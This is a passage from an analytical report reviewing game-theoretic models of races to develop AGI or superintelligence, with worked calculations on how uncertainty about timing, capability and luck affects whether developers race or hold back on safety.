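Spreading the arrival chance around the same average lengthens the average wait, as it does with the yearly chance of success. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, describes a related effect in how people value future rewards, where an unknown but constant risk acts like one that falls with delay. If the arrival chance is equally likely to be 5 or 35 percent, it averages 20 percent in the first round. If AGI has not arrived after ten rounds, the average falls to about 6 percent.

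The spread has the same effect as moving AGI further into the future, so payoffs before AGI matter more. Uncertainty can turn a race into stable restraint if those payoffs favor holding back, or restraint into a race if they favor speed. A small spread may change nothing, as the second row shows. Even where restraint can hold, mutual acceleration may also be an equilibrium.

The result is different if the average wait stays fixed. Suppose the countries think that either one or seven rounds will pass before AGI, with even odds. The average is still four, so both sides of the condition are the same as before and nothing changes. The corresponding arrival chances are 50 and 12.5 percent, though, and they average 31 percent, not 20. (With the grim-trigger agreement, a spread of this kind does matter a little. In the earlier example it makes restraint slightly harder, because AGI is more likely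 to arrive in the very next round, before any punishment.)

So in this game, the direction of the effect depends on whether speed brings benefits before AGI arrives, and on which average is held fixed as uncertainty grows. In the memoryless race, by contrast, more uncertainty slowed developers slightly when the average discovery rate was held fixed, but made them work much harder when the average wait was held fixed. The two games differ partly because developers in the memoryless race learned the rate before choosing their effort and could adapt to it.

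Learning the arrival chance in advance matters here too. Suppose holding back is beneficial before AGI and the chance is either 5 or 35 percent. Countries can sustain restraint if they don't know which. If they find out before they choose, restraint is possible at 5 percent but not at 35 percent. Learning that the chance was exactly 20 percent, the average they had expected, would also start a race. In the opposite case, where speed is beneficial before AGI, learning this would make restraint possible.

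These reversals occur only if the countries are patient. RAND's formula gives a payoff in the twentieth round the same weight as one in the first, and most of the extra rounds come from the slow case. If the countries discount later payoffs by more than about 16 percent per round, moving from a known 20 percent to an even bet between 5 and 35 percent no longer changes the outcome in either example. A round could last a month or several years, and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for the countries to stay below that rate.

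### A fixed date with a random disguise

In RAND's game, acceleration affects which country develops AGI first but not when AGI arrives. The chance that it arrives in a given round is the same whether both countries accelerate or both are cautious. This is a strange feature for a model of a race, but it keeps the condition simple. If acceleration also brought AGI sooner, it would cut short the interim payoffs and give impatient countries another reason to accelerate.

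The countries also learn nothing as rounds pass. Someone who started out thinking that a 5 percent and a 35 percent chance of AGI per round were equally likely would be almost certain of the lower figure after ten rounds without AGI. They might then want to change pace, but the simple version doesn't allow that. The chance also stays fixed as research accumulates, which Abraham and colleagues recognise as a limitation. They suggest letting it change over time.

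They also assume that AGI is certain to arrive eventually. If the countries in the extension above think there is even a 1 percent chance that AGI is impossible, the expected number of rounds becomes infinite, just as the average wait did for some beliefs about the strength of AI's feedback loop. Without discounting, the result then depends only on the sign of C − F, and the prize for reaching AGI first no longer matters. Few people would accept that as a description of AI companies, so any serious use of the model has to discount later payoffs.

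### Near and distant finishes

In an earlier model, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), two developers race through a known number of rounds towards a large final prize and share a smaller benefit in every round. A safe developer pays a cost each round. An unsafe one skips that cost and moves faster, so it can reach the prize sooner, but it risks a setback that destroys everything it has earned. It also earns nothing in any round in which someone discovers its behaviour. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

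In the main example, the final prize is 10,000, the shared benefit is 4 per round, safe developers give up 1 per round, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. Averaged over a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the shared benefit. Over a million rounds, it is worth only 0.01 per round. With a 60 percent risk of a setback, unsafe developers took over in short races and safe ones in long races.

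The long race favours safety because an unsafe developer expects to earn less per round than a safe one. Two safe developers each earn 1 per round, which is half the shared benefit minus the cost of safety. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes a larger share, worth about 2.2 per round if the chance of discovery is 10 percent, but the risk of a setback reduces its expected earnings to less than 0.9. In RAND's terms, C is greater than F. If the setback risk were only 30 percent, the unsafe developer would expect about 1.5 per round, and speed would be the better choice even in a very long race.

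At this speed advantage, Han and colleagues found that private and shared interests conflict in short races only in a middle range of risk. Below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and also gives developers the highest average payoff. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. Above 78 percent, the danger alone is enough to make safe development spread. Adding competitors widens the middle range, because one unsafe developer is enough to win the race.

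In long races, developers can instead be more cautious than would maximise their average payoff. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators might then need to encourage risk-taking. But they measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff, so that advice would not follow if a setback also harmed people outside the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) later used similar payoffs in a race that ends at random.

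Han and colleagues say that regulators need to know only whether the finish is near or distant, not its exact date. They do not consider developers who are unsure which it is. This reference's own calculation from their payoffs suggests that such uncertainty could encourage unsafe development. With a 60 percent setback risk and a 10 percent chance of discovery, always-safe development is more likely to displace always-unsafe development than the reverse only if the prize is worth less than about 0.46 per round. In a race known to last 40,000 rounds, the prize is worth 0.25 per round, so safe development has the advantage. If the race is equally likely to last 10,000 or 70,000 rounds, the average length is the same, but the prize is worth an average of 0.57 per round, so unsafe development has the advantage.

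In RAND's simple version, a spread of this kind had no effect. The results differ because Han and colleagues measure each developer's success by its earnings per round, so a large prize in a short race counts heavily. If developers compared total earnings instead, only the average length of the race would matter.

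## A race of random steps to a hidden finish line

In RAND's game, each country picks a pace and AGI eventually arrives, but neither country is ever ahead, so neither can worry about being behind. That worry is a large part of what people fear about an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. To test whether an unknown finish line strengthens the fear of falling behind, a model needs a leader, a follower and steps that can make them change places.

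### When a small lead settles the race

In a race without luck, being slightly behind can be as bad as being far behind. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner of such a race often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all.

Fudenberg and colleagues had worked out the reason in 1983 for a race that is profitable for one firm but not for two. Both firms lose money at first, and their prospects improve with experience. The firm with a head start is the first to reach the point where it would break even if both stayed to the end. It then has no reason to leave, but the follower still does. The follower foresees this and quits at the start, even if luck decides the final discovery.

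A follower may stay in the race because it could get lucky and make a preliminary discovery first, and the leader may then quit. Depending on the costs and odds, the follower drops out immediately, stays until a certain date, or keeps going unless the leader makes the preliminary discovery early. Overtaking becomes less valuable over time, because a leader with enough experience would stay in even if the follower made that discovery first.

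Their example of delayed information involves no luck. In each period, a firm can take one step, or two at more than double the cost, and it learns what its rival did only after the period ends. A firm two steps behind quits, while a firm one step behind sometimes tries to catch up. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two cost 12 (this reference's own numbers). If the leader has three steps left and the follower four, the leader takes two steps 68 percent of the time, in case the follower is trying to catch up. The follower quits 96 percent of the time. If the two were level, both would take two steps. Halving the delay halves the lead that a follower will try to overcome.

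The same kind of delay could create a leader today. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two AI firms that have agreed to develop at less than full speed. If one secretly races, the other responds only when it finds out. A firm that worked at full speed for six months while its rival worked at half speed would be three months ahead, and a rival with the same top speed could not catch up. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before they deploy it.

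*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models a race in which each firm needs two breakthroughs to win and keeps the first one secret, so neither can see its rival's progress. A firm that hasn't made its first breakthrough becomes more and more convinced that its rival has, and reduces its effort. It never becomes certain, because a rival that had made the first breakthrough long ago would probably have finished by now. After its own first breakthrough, a firm works harder, and its effort keeps rising because the race is increasingly likely to be close.

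### A hidden finish line is not enough

Suppose nobody knows where the finish line is, but both developers move at the same steady speed. The follower would never win, because the leader reaches every point first. Not knowing the distance helps the follower only if the follower could overtake the leader.

In the main model of Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), the contest ends at a random moment, and whoever is ahead then takes the whole prize. Each contestant can make steady progress or gamble on an uncertain approach. A follower that stays in the contest always gambles, even if gambling is slower on average, because with steady progress it would keep spending and still lose. If it falls too far behind, it quits.

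How far behind the follower can fall before it quits depends on how variable the gamble is. A calculation made for this reference from Liu's equations assumes a contest that lasts five years on average, a prize worth fifty years of research costs and a discount rate of 5 percent. The gamble is as fast on average as the steady approach, but after one year its result typically differs from the average by six months' progress. The follower then quits when it is about 20 months behind. If the typical difference is three months, it quits at about 10 months. As the gamble becomes less variable, this limit shrinks to zero, and any lead makes the follower quit, even though nobody knows when the contest will end.

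The leader in Liu's model may also take risks. Suppose the uncertain approach is somewhat faster on average, but not by enough to be worth the risk without a rival. The leader then adopts it when the follower is close to quitting, hoping to drive the follower out. Similarly, a clear lead might not make an AI developer more cautious.

### Even odds on every step

The strongest case that uncertainty speeds up a race combines random steps with a finish line at an unknown distance. The example below is this reference's own calculation. Two developers race to a finish line n steps away, and the first to reach it wins everything. Each developer is equally likely to take the next step.

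If both know n, the race works like a "best of 2n − 1" match. The next step decides the match only if the other 2n − 2 steps would split evenly. A developer already has an even chance of getting the next step, so actually getting it raises the chance of winning by half the probability of an even split:

gain from the next step = ½ × C(2n − 2, n − 1) / 4^(n − 1)

Here C(2n − 2, n − 1) is the number of ways to divide 2n − 2 steps equally. For level rivals, the gain is 0.50 with one step left, 0.25 with two, 0.19 with three, 0.16 with four and 0.14 with five.

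The value of the next step falls steeply at first as the remaining distance grows, then flattens out, so uncertainty about the distance raises the step's average value. If both developers know that three steps remain, the next one is worth 0.19 of the prize. If they think that one or five remain, with equal odds, the average distance is still three steps, but the next one is worth 0.32. Missing the step lowers a developer's chance of winning by as much as taking it raises it, so the gap between the two outcomes grows from 38 to 64 percentage points.

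Most of the increase comes from the possibility that the next step is the last. If the developers instead think that two or four steps remain, the increase is only 0.20. The average wait hardly matters here. With three steps for each to complete, the developers take an average of 4.1 steps between them before someone wins, compared with 4.3 if the distance is one or five, so at a steady pace the average wait is almost the same.

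Uncertainty also gives a follower one step behind more reason to hurry. The next step is worth 0.16 to the follower when both racers know that the leader has three steps left, and 0.19 when they know only that the leader has either one or five left. But the follower's chance of winning falls from 0.34 to 0.31, because it will probably lose if the leader needs only one more step.

So far the odds have been fixed, but in a real race they depend on effort. In Kocourek's model, each firm's cost rises with the square of its effort, and when both firms can see each other's progress, each chooses an effort proportional to how much the next breakthrough would improve its position. The table adds the efforts that these costs produce in our example, with a prize of 1 and no discounting. "Known" means that the leader, or each developer if they are level, has three steps left. "Hidden" means one or five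 steps left, with equal odds.

| Position | Gain with even odds, known | Gain with even odds, hidden | Chosen effort, known | Chosen effort, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| One step ahead | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| One step behind | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Two steps ahead | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Two steps behind | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

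Uncertainty about where the finish is intensifies a race mainly when the rivals are close. It raises the effort of level rivals by 60 percent and that of a follower one step behind by about 20 percent, but it makes almost no difference to the effort of a follower two steps behind.

With even odds, a step is worth the same to both developers. But when they can choose how hard to work, the leader works harder, because a follower that catches up only enters a hard-fought contest between equals, while a leader that extends its lead can expect an easier finish. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found that the leader makes the greater effort, and that both efforts rise as the gap narrows. Cao (2014), in *Racing under uncertainty*, shows that followers are similarly discouraged under a wider range of cost functions, in a model that allows for unequal rivals. In *Dynamic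 Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the leader also invests more, while the follower is more likely to choose a riskier path.

Nobody quits in this example, because a very small effort costs almost nothing. If staying in the race had a large fixed cost, such as a data centre that must be paid for no matter how researchers use it, a follower two steps behind would have little reason to pay it.

### If the first step is not the last

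The higher effort may not last. Suppose again that one or five steps remain. If one developer takes the first step and the race continues, both learn that the distance was five. The leader now has four steps left, more than the three it expected before taking that step. The gain from the next step drops from 0.32 to 0.14. If the follower then catches up, so both have four steps left, the gain is 0.16.

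When the finish line is known, the pattern is the opposite. The table shows the average gain from each step, counting only races still undecided when that step is taken, with even odds throughout.

| Step in the race | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps to complete, known | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.50 | – | – | – | – |
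| One or five, unknown at the start | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Averaged over all the steps of many such races, the gain is 0.23 with a known finish and 0.20 with a hidden one. When developers choose their effort, their combined effort per step is also lower with a hidden finish, by about 12 percent on average. So uncertainty speeds up the start of this race a lot, but slows down the rest enough to make the overall average slightly lower.

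Much of the later slowdown occurs because developers learn that the finish is far away when the race continues past its first step. Not every belief about the distance has this effect. If each step has a one-in-three chance of being the last, whatever has happened before, the average distance is again three steps, but developers learn nothing about the distance as the race goes on. The gain is then half the square root of that chance, or 0.29, whenever the developers are level, whether on the first step or the fiftieth. This belief comes closest to the idea that any improvement might set off runaway self-improvement, and it produces a steady urgency that doesn't build towards the end.

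Where AI developers think the threshold might lie matters as much as how uncertain they are. A developer that expects it either at the next major model or after many more breakthroughs should race now and slow down if that model falls short. One that thinks every model is equally likely to reach the threshold has no reason to slow down. Both cases assume the developer believes the threshold exists. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that, in a single-decision contest, doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can make a mutual pause rational in more cases.

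### When past work still counts

The example assumes that research leaves no trace until it completes a step. Half-finished work is worth nothing, and a developer with four steps left is in the same position whether it has spent a week or a year on the next one. Doraszelski removed this assumption in his 2003 model, which has no steps. Each firm builds up knowledge that fades with time, and its yearly chance of success is

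a × current effort + b × (knowledge)^ψ

where a and b measure how productive each source is. If ψ is 1, each extra unit of knowledge adds equally to the chance of success. If ψ is above 1, each adds more than the one before.

Knowledge keeps contributing even when the firm works less, so a firm with a lot of it can ease off. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. With ψ equal to 1, the follower worked harder than the leader in every one of the several hundred cases whose numerical solutions he accepted. In one of them, the leader began with one and a half times the knowledge that both firms would eventually settle at, and the follower began with none. The follower won 14 percent of races that ended almost at once and 28 percent of all races. The follower closed much of the gap, but the leader kept its advantage despite cutting its effort.

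With ψ equal to 2, the follower often works less than the leader at first, because its early research adds little to its chance of success. Once it has enough knowledge of its own, it starts to work harder than the leader. The follower worked harder at every stage in only 13 percent of cases.

The stage at which the race was most intense also depended on ψ. For a given total of knowledge, when ψ was 1, the firms spent most when one was far ahead. When ψ was 2, they usually spent most when they were level, as in the step race. Doraszelski did not test what happens when firms become less certain of their distance from success, so his results cannot show whether a hidden finish raises effort. They show that being slightly behind does not always discourage a firm, and he cites studies of computer and disk-drive makers in which the firms that had fallen behind tried harder to innovate.

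AI may favour followers less than Doraszelski's formula implies. The formula adds past and current effort together, so a firm with enough knowledge would win without more work. He notes that if the two were multiplied instead, past work would be useless without current effort, and the leader would have more reason to keep working. Recursive self-improvement seems closer to multiplication, because a more capable AI makes each further hour of research or computing time more productive. That would favour a leader that keeps going. But his model leaves out the spread of ideas between firms, which is common in AI and helps followers.

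### If second place still pays

In the step race, a second prize reduces the value of every step by the same proportion. If the loser receives half of what the winner does, the gain for level rivals with a hidden finish falls from 0.32 to 0.16, below the 0.19 for a known finish when the winner takes all. A second prize of more than about 41 percent of the first would cancel the boost from uncertainty, so a race with a hidden finish and a bearable loss could be calmer than a winner-takes-all race with a known finish. If both races had the same two prizes, uncertainty would still raise the opening gain by 70 percent.

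Firms also have a reason to slow down because they discount future payments. The loser in Doraszelski's race is paid only when somebody succeeds, so a rival's progress brings that payment closer. When the loser can copy the discovery freely and at once, both firms receive the same amount, and each would rather let the other do the work. Doraszelski describes this as a change from a race to pre-empt the rival into a waiting game. Firms in the waiting game do less research than would maximize their joint profit, while firms in a winner-takes-everything race do more.

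A second prize can also keep a follower from quitting, if only those still in the race can collect it. Liu extended the contest to ask how to divide a fixed prize budget so that the follower stays in for as long as possible. With a small budget, the winner should receive everything. With a larger one, two nearly equal prizes keep both contestants in until the end. Liu's contestants choose whether to stay and how to work, but not how hard, so near-equal prizes cannot reduce their effort. AI developers could ease off, as Doraszelski's firms do, so a generous second prize might keep more of them in the race but with each working less hard.

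## A contest in which chance helps decide the winner

In the step race, a developer can change its effort after every step. A simpler kind of model has each developer choose just once how much safety to give up for speed. Such a model can't show how a race develops, but it isolates one kind of uncertainty, the chance that the better-placed developer loses anyway.

### Paying for speed with safety

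*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) begins with a contest that involves no luck. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

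A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − η if a rival's AI works, where η is the level of enmity. If η is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if η is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Since abandoning all safety adds 1 to a team's score, μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

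The result depends on what the teams know. With two teams:

- If neither knows any capability, not even its own, both choose s = μ/(2η). Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each win instead of a loss is worth ηs. It also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases that the team would win anyway. The gain and the cost balance at this level of safety.
- If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(1 + η). Weak teams take the most risk.
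- If both know everything, the leader's safety is its lead divided by η. Suppose η is 1 and the lead is 0.3. The follower loses nothing by abandoning safety altogether, so the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.3 to stay in front, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

Safety never exceeds 1 in these cases. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated for this reference from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

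| Enmity η | Capability range μ | No capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The teams are safest when they know neither team's capability. Whether it is more dangerous for them to know only their own capability or to know both teams' capabilities depends on μ and η. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, and such wins soon become rare as μ grows. Teams that know both capabilities take large risks when their capabilities are close, which remains fairly common.

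Armstrong and colleagues argue that AI researchers are effectively ignorant of their own ability to build AI, because they know what resources they have but not how hard AI is or which route leads there. On this reading, not knowing how near the threshold is would make developers more careful.

That holds for doubt about routes, because teams on different routes can't tell which of them is ahead, but not for doubt about difficulty that all teams share. If AI turns out to be harder for everyone by the same amount, every score falls but the order stays the same, so no team has a new reason to cut corners. In this contest, publishing an estimate of the distance to the threshold would change nothing, but publishing a ranking of developers could make the race more dangerous.

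More competitors usually also make the race more dangerous. When η and μ are both 1, five ignorant teams choose a safety level of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for two. (When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if μ is large, because the winner is then less likely to be weak.) Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed.

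### How much a small lead is worth

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this contest. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and each state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety. The better performer now wins only with a certain probability:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

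Here e is the constant 2.718..., and m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. If m is very large, the better performer is almost certain to win, as in the original contest. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness where researchers must search a wide space of ideas, and high decisiveness where a new technology is the next version of an existing one.

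The next table shows the chance of disaster when both states know both capabilities and η is 1. The figures are this reference's own calculation from the model.

| Leader's advantage in capability | m = 3 | m = 10 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 | 12% | 18% | 0% |

Luck makes evenly matched rivals much safer. Each keeps a safety level of 2/m, because cutting corners helps less when the better performer often loses. When one side has a large lead, a little luck makes the race more dangerous. Without luck, a leader that is ahead by 1 can be completely safe. At m = 10, the follower has some chance of winning, so it gives up almost 90 percent of its safety and wins 11 percent of the time. About half of the danger comes from those wins, and the rest comes from the leader, which cuts its own safety by a tenth in response.

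Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know only their own capability, or neither state's, greater decisiveness always raises the risk averaged over all possible capabilities, unless that risk is zero. For the case where both capabilities are public, they prove only that a race without luck is riskier than one decided entirely by luck. In their simulations, the risk rises steeply with decisiveness, then falls slightly once m, the measure of decisiveness, exceeds about 20.

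They illustrate the effect with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. It then greatly increased spending and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

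This history is consistent with a race that intensifies as success becomes more certain. But the bomb was also getting nearer, and the United States had entered the war, so it's impossible to say how much of the change greater certainty caused. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states that foresee rapid progress to believe that decisiveness is high.

### Finding out how strong the rival is

In this model, revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, because the follower has little to gain from taking risks. If they turn out to be close, they cut safety drastically, and they cut it most when a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

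In the main example, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness, m, is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. As decisiveness falls, near-equal rivals who know each other's capability quickly become more cautious, because a small advantage no longer wins the race. States that know only their own capability become cautious more slowly.

The difference can be small even at high decisiveness. With the same μ and η but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in both cases. If nobody knows any team's capability, the risk is 20 percent without luck, 11 percent at m = 10 and 1 percent at m = 5.

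The Cold War offers an example of each effect. Secrecy made the missile race worse. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials, who couldn't check, believed they were far behind and built missiles in a hurry. In 1961 they discovered that the Soviet Union had four missiles to their 40. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, was public and showed that the two countries were close, so the United States sped up a satellite programme that it had not treated as urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer such cases as illustrations. The cases don't test the model, because the researchers themselves judged how close the rivals were and what each knew.

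A lab can know how capable a rival is without having its methods. In Gan's model, three AI labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, but the labs would take 69 if they chose the pace together. They would also slow to 69 months if each lab immediately published everything it learned about increasing capability. The labs would then stay level, which is the most dangerous position for Armstrong's teams, but none could get ahead by working faster because the others would have its results at once. Gan notes that real publications appear late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

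By preventing secret leads like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness also makes it easier to sustain pacing, in which firms choose to develop more slowly than they could. A contest in which each firm chooses only once leaves out this benefit of knowing what a rival is doing.

### More variation does not always mean less effort

*How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) models a contest in which each contestant's result is its effort plus a random amount, and the best result wins. It shows that more luck reduces effort among equal contestants, as economists have long held, only if "more luck" is defined in a precise sense.

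Making the random amount more variable isn't enough on its own to change how hard contestants work. In one of their examples, the random amount lies between −1 and 1 and is most likely to be near zero. In another, it is most likely to be near either end of that range. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is three times as large in the second example, but two contestants work exactly as hard as in the first. This is because a little extra effort changes the winner only when the two contestants' random amounts are almost equal, which is just as likely in both examples.

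Greater uncertainty reduces effort for every number of contestants and every set of prizes only if luck becomes more dispersed throughout its range. Drugov and Ryvkin define this to mean that no gap between two percentiles shrinks and some gaps grow. So even when the uncertainty is only about who will win, we can't conclude that contestants will work less just because it has increased.

Unequal contestants may work harder when luck plays a larger part. Wang (2010), in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, studied how accurately an organiser should reward the better performance when two contestants differ in ability. If the difference is large enough, there is an optimal accuracy level for the organiser, and it falls as the difference grows. According to Drugov and Ryvkin, this level maximises total effort, so rivals of very different ability work hardest when luck plays a substantial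 part. They add that effort can fall when luck plays very little part, because some contestants drop out.

### Racing or pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two states trying to develop superintelligence as players in a similar contest. It concludes that certainty encourages racing and that moderate uncertainty leaves more room for a pause.

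A state chooses either to race or to pause. A pause here means complete safety, and the pausing state may still win. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P(win) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability and σ measures technological uncertainty. This is the same formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with 1/σ in place of m. So σ = 0.1 means a decisiveness of 10, and σ = 0.2 means a decisiveness of 5.

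If the rival pauses, the leader prefers to pause when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P(lose) − 1

The other symbols are:

- C is the cost of a catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1.
- W is the winner's advantage. A state that loses safely receives 1 − W, so W = 1 means that it receives nothing.
- s is the chance that a racing state's superintelligence is safe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, which leaves a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They chose this figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers.
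- P(lose) is the leader's chance of losing if both make the same choice, or 1 − P(win).

The right side is the smallest loss from catastrophe that makes the leader pause. The table gives this threshold for each state with W = 1 and s = 0.85, calculated for this reference from the paper's formulas.

| Position | Rival's choice | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Pause | 1.59 | 0.76 |
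| Level | Race | 8.86 | 2.16 |
| Ahead by 0.15 | Pause | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Ahead by 0.15 | Race | 2.60 | 1.03 |
| Behind by 0.15 | Pause | 3.23 | 1.39 |
| Behind by 0.15 | Race | 15.13 | 3.30 |

Doubling σ makes a pause more attractive in five of the six rows. For level rivals, this is because racing adds less to a state's chance of winning when σ is larger. Racing against a rival that pauses raises that chance from 50 to 82 percent if σ is 0.1, but only to 68 percent if σ is 0.2, while a winner that has raced faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe in both cases. In this model, greater σ makes level rivals more willing to pause whatever the values of W and s.

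The exception is a leader whose rival pauses. With a lead of 0.15, its chance of winning without racing is 82 percent at σ = 0.1 but only 68 percent at σ = 0.2, so it gains more from speed at σ = 0.2. This changes the decision only for a leader with little fear of catastrophe. With W = 1 and C = 0, which means that a catastrophe is no worse than losing safely, the leader would pause at σ = 0.1 but race at σ = 0.2. The value of C below which it races peaks at 0.14 near σ = 0.17 and then falls.

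If the lead is twice as large, chance also makes the leader more willing to race against a rival that is racing. The threshold rises from −0.06 to 0.15 as σ doubles. This is consistent with Wang's result for unequal contestants.

A mutual pause depends on the more reluctant state, which is the follower. With a gap of 0.15, the loss from catastrophe needed for both to pause falls from 3.23 to 1.39. So the main result holds in this example, even though chance makes the leader less restrained. Making defeat less painful works about as well. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7 while σ stays at 0.1, the threshold for evenly matched rivals drops from 1.59 to 0.81.

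Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the capability gap. They conjecture that uncertainty about it would make a stable pause more likely, citing Armstrong and colleagues. The results of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest caution, because in their example secrecy is safer than openness at a decisiveness of 10 but more dangerous at 5. These values correspond to σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. The comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in other ways, notably that states in one can choose any level of safety.

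The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. This affiliation is relevant when judging how the preprint interprets σ, but it is no reason to reject the algebra, which anyone can check.

### Who wins and when

In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ represents luck in who wins the race. A larger σ moves the two states' odds closer to even, but it doesn't make superintelligence less likely to arrive or change when it arrives. One of the states always wins, even if both pause. So although Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, it doesn't represent that uncertainty, or uncertainty about how near the threshold is.

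Doubt about whether the threshold exists at all would have a different effect. Suppose there is a probability q that it can be reached, and that if it can't, a state does equally well by racing or pausing. The difference in expected payoff between racing and pausing is then multiplied by q, but its sign stays the same. All the thresholds in the table would therefore be the same whether q was 100 percent or 10 percent.

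Doubt matters only if racing brings a loss or benefit that doesn't depend on success. For evenly matched rivals with σ = 0.1 and C = 1, racing against a rival that pauses brings an expected gain of 0.07. If racing also brings a loss of 0.02 whatever happens, a state that puts q below about 28 percent should pause. If speed brings other benefits before the threshold, as it might in RAND's game, doubt about q could instead encourage racing.

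In Gan's model, chance helps decide the winner even though there is no uncertainty about timing. The labs know how long each will take at a given pace, but arriving earlier only improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. A one-month lead raises its odds against a rival by about 8 percent. Gan chose this figure, rather than measuring it, so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, the share the model assumes.

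A defender of Roussel and colleagues could reply that the two kinds of uncertainty go together in practice. If nobody knows what superintelligence requires, a lead in chips or researchers may be a poor guide to who will get there first. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly associate low decisiveness with a search through many possible ideas. The argument is reasonable if developers are trying different approaches, but if they are all scaling up similar systems, they could be very unsure how far they have to go and still have little doubt about who is ahead.

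A second possible reply is that a long wait gives luck more time to change the order. That is true, but uncertainty about the length of the wait can make luck matter less. In an example made up for this report, two developers start level. Luck typically puts one of them six months ahead after a year, and the typical gap grows with the square root of time. If both know that the race will end after five years, an extra month of progress at the start raises a developer's chance of winning by 3.0 percentage points. If the race is equally likely to end after one year or nine, the average wait is still five years, but the extra month adds 4.4 points.

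As in the step race, most of the increase comes from the possibility of an early end, because luck would then have little time to cancel an advantage. For the same reason, a developer that starts six months ahead wins 74 percent of the time when the date is uncertain and 67 percent when it is known. Uncertainty about the date moves the odds further from even and gives level rivals more reason to hurry, whereas raising σ would bring the odds closer to even.

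## A race in which nobody knows how fast discovery comes

When each developer chooses only once, neither can learn during the race. In a longer race, every year without success is evidence that the problem is harder than the developers thought, or impossible. The memoryless race left this out because both developers learned the discovery rate before they began. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that compete without knowing the discovery rate. As time passes without success, they become more pessimistic, spend less on research and may leave the race. This growing pessimism is probably the best reason to expect uncertainty to slow a race to self-improvement.

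### How failure changes a belief

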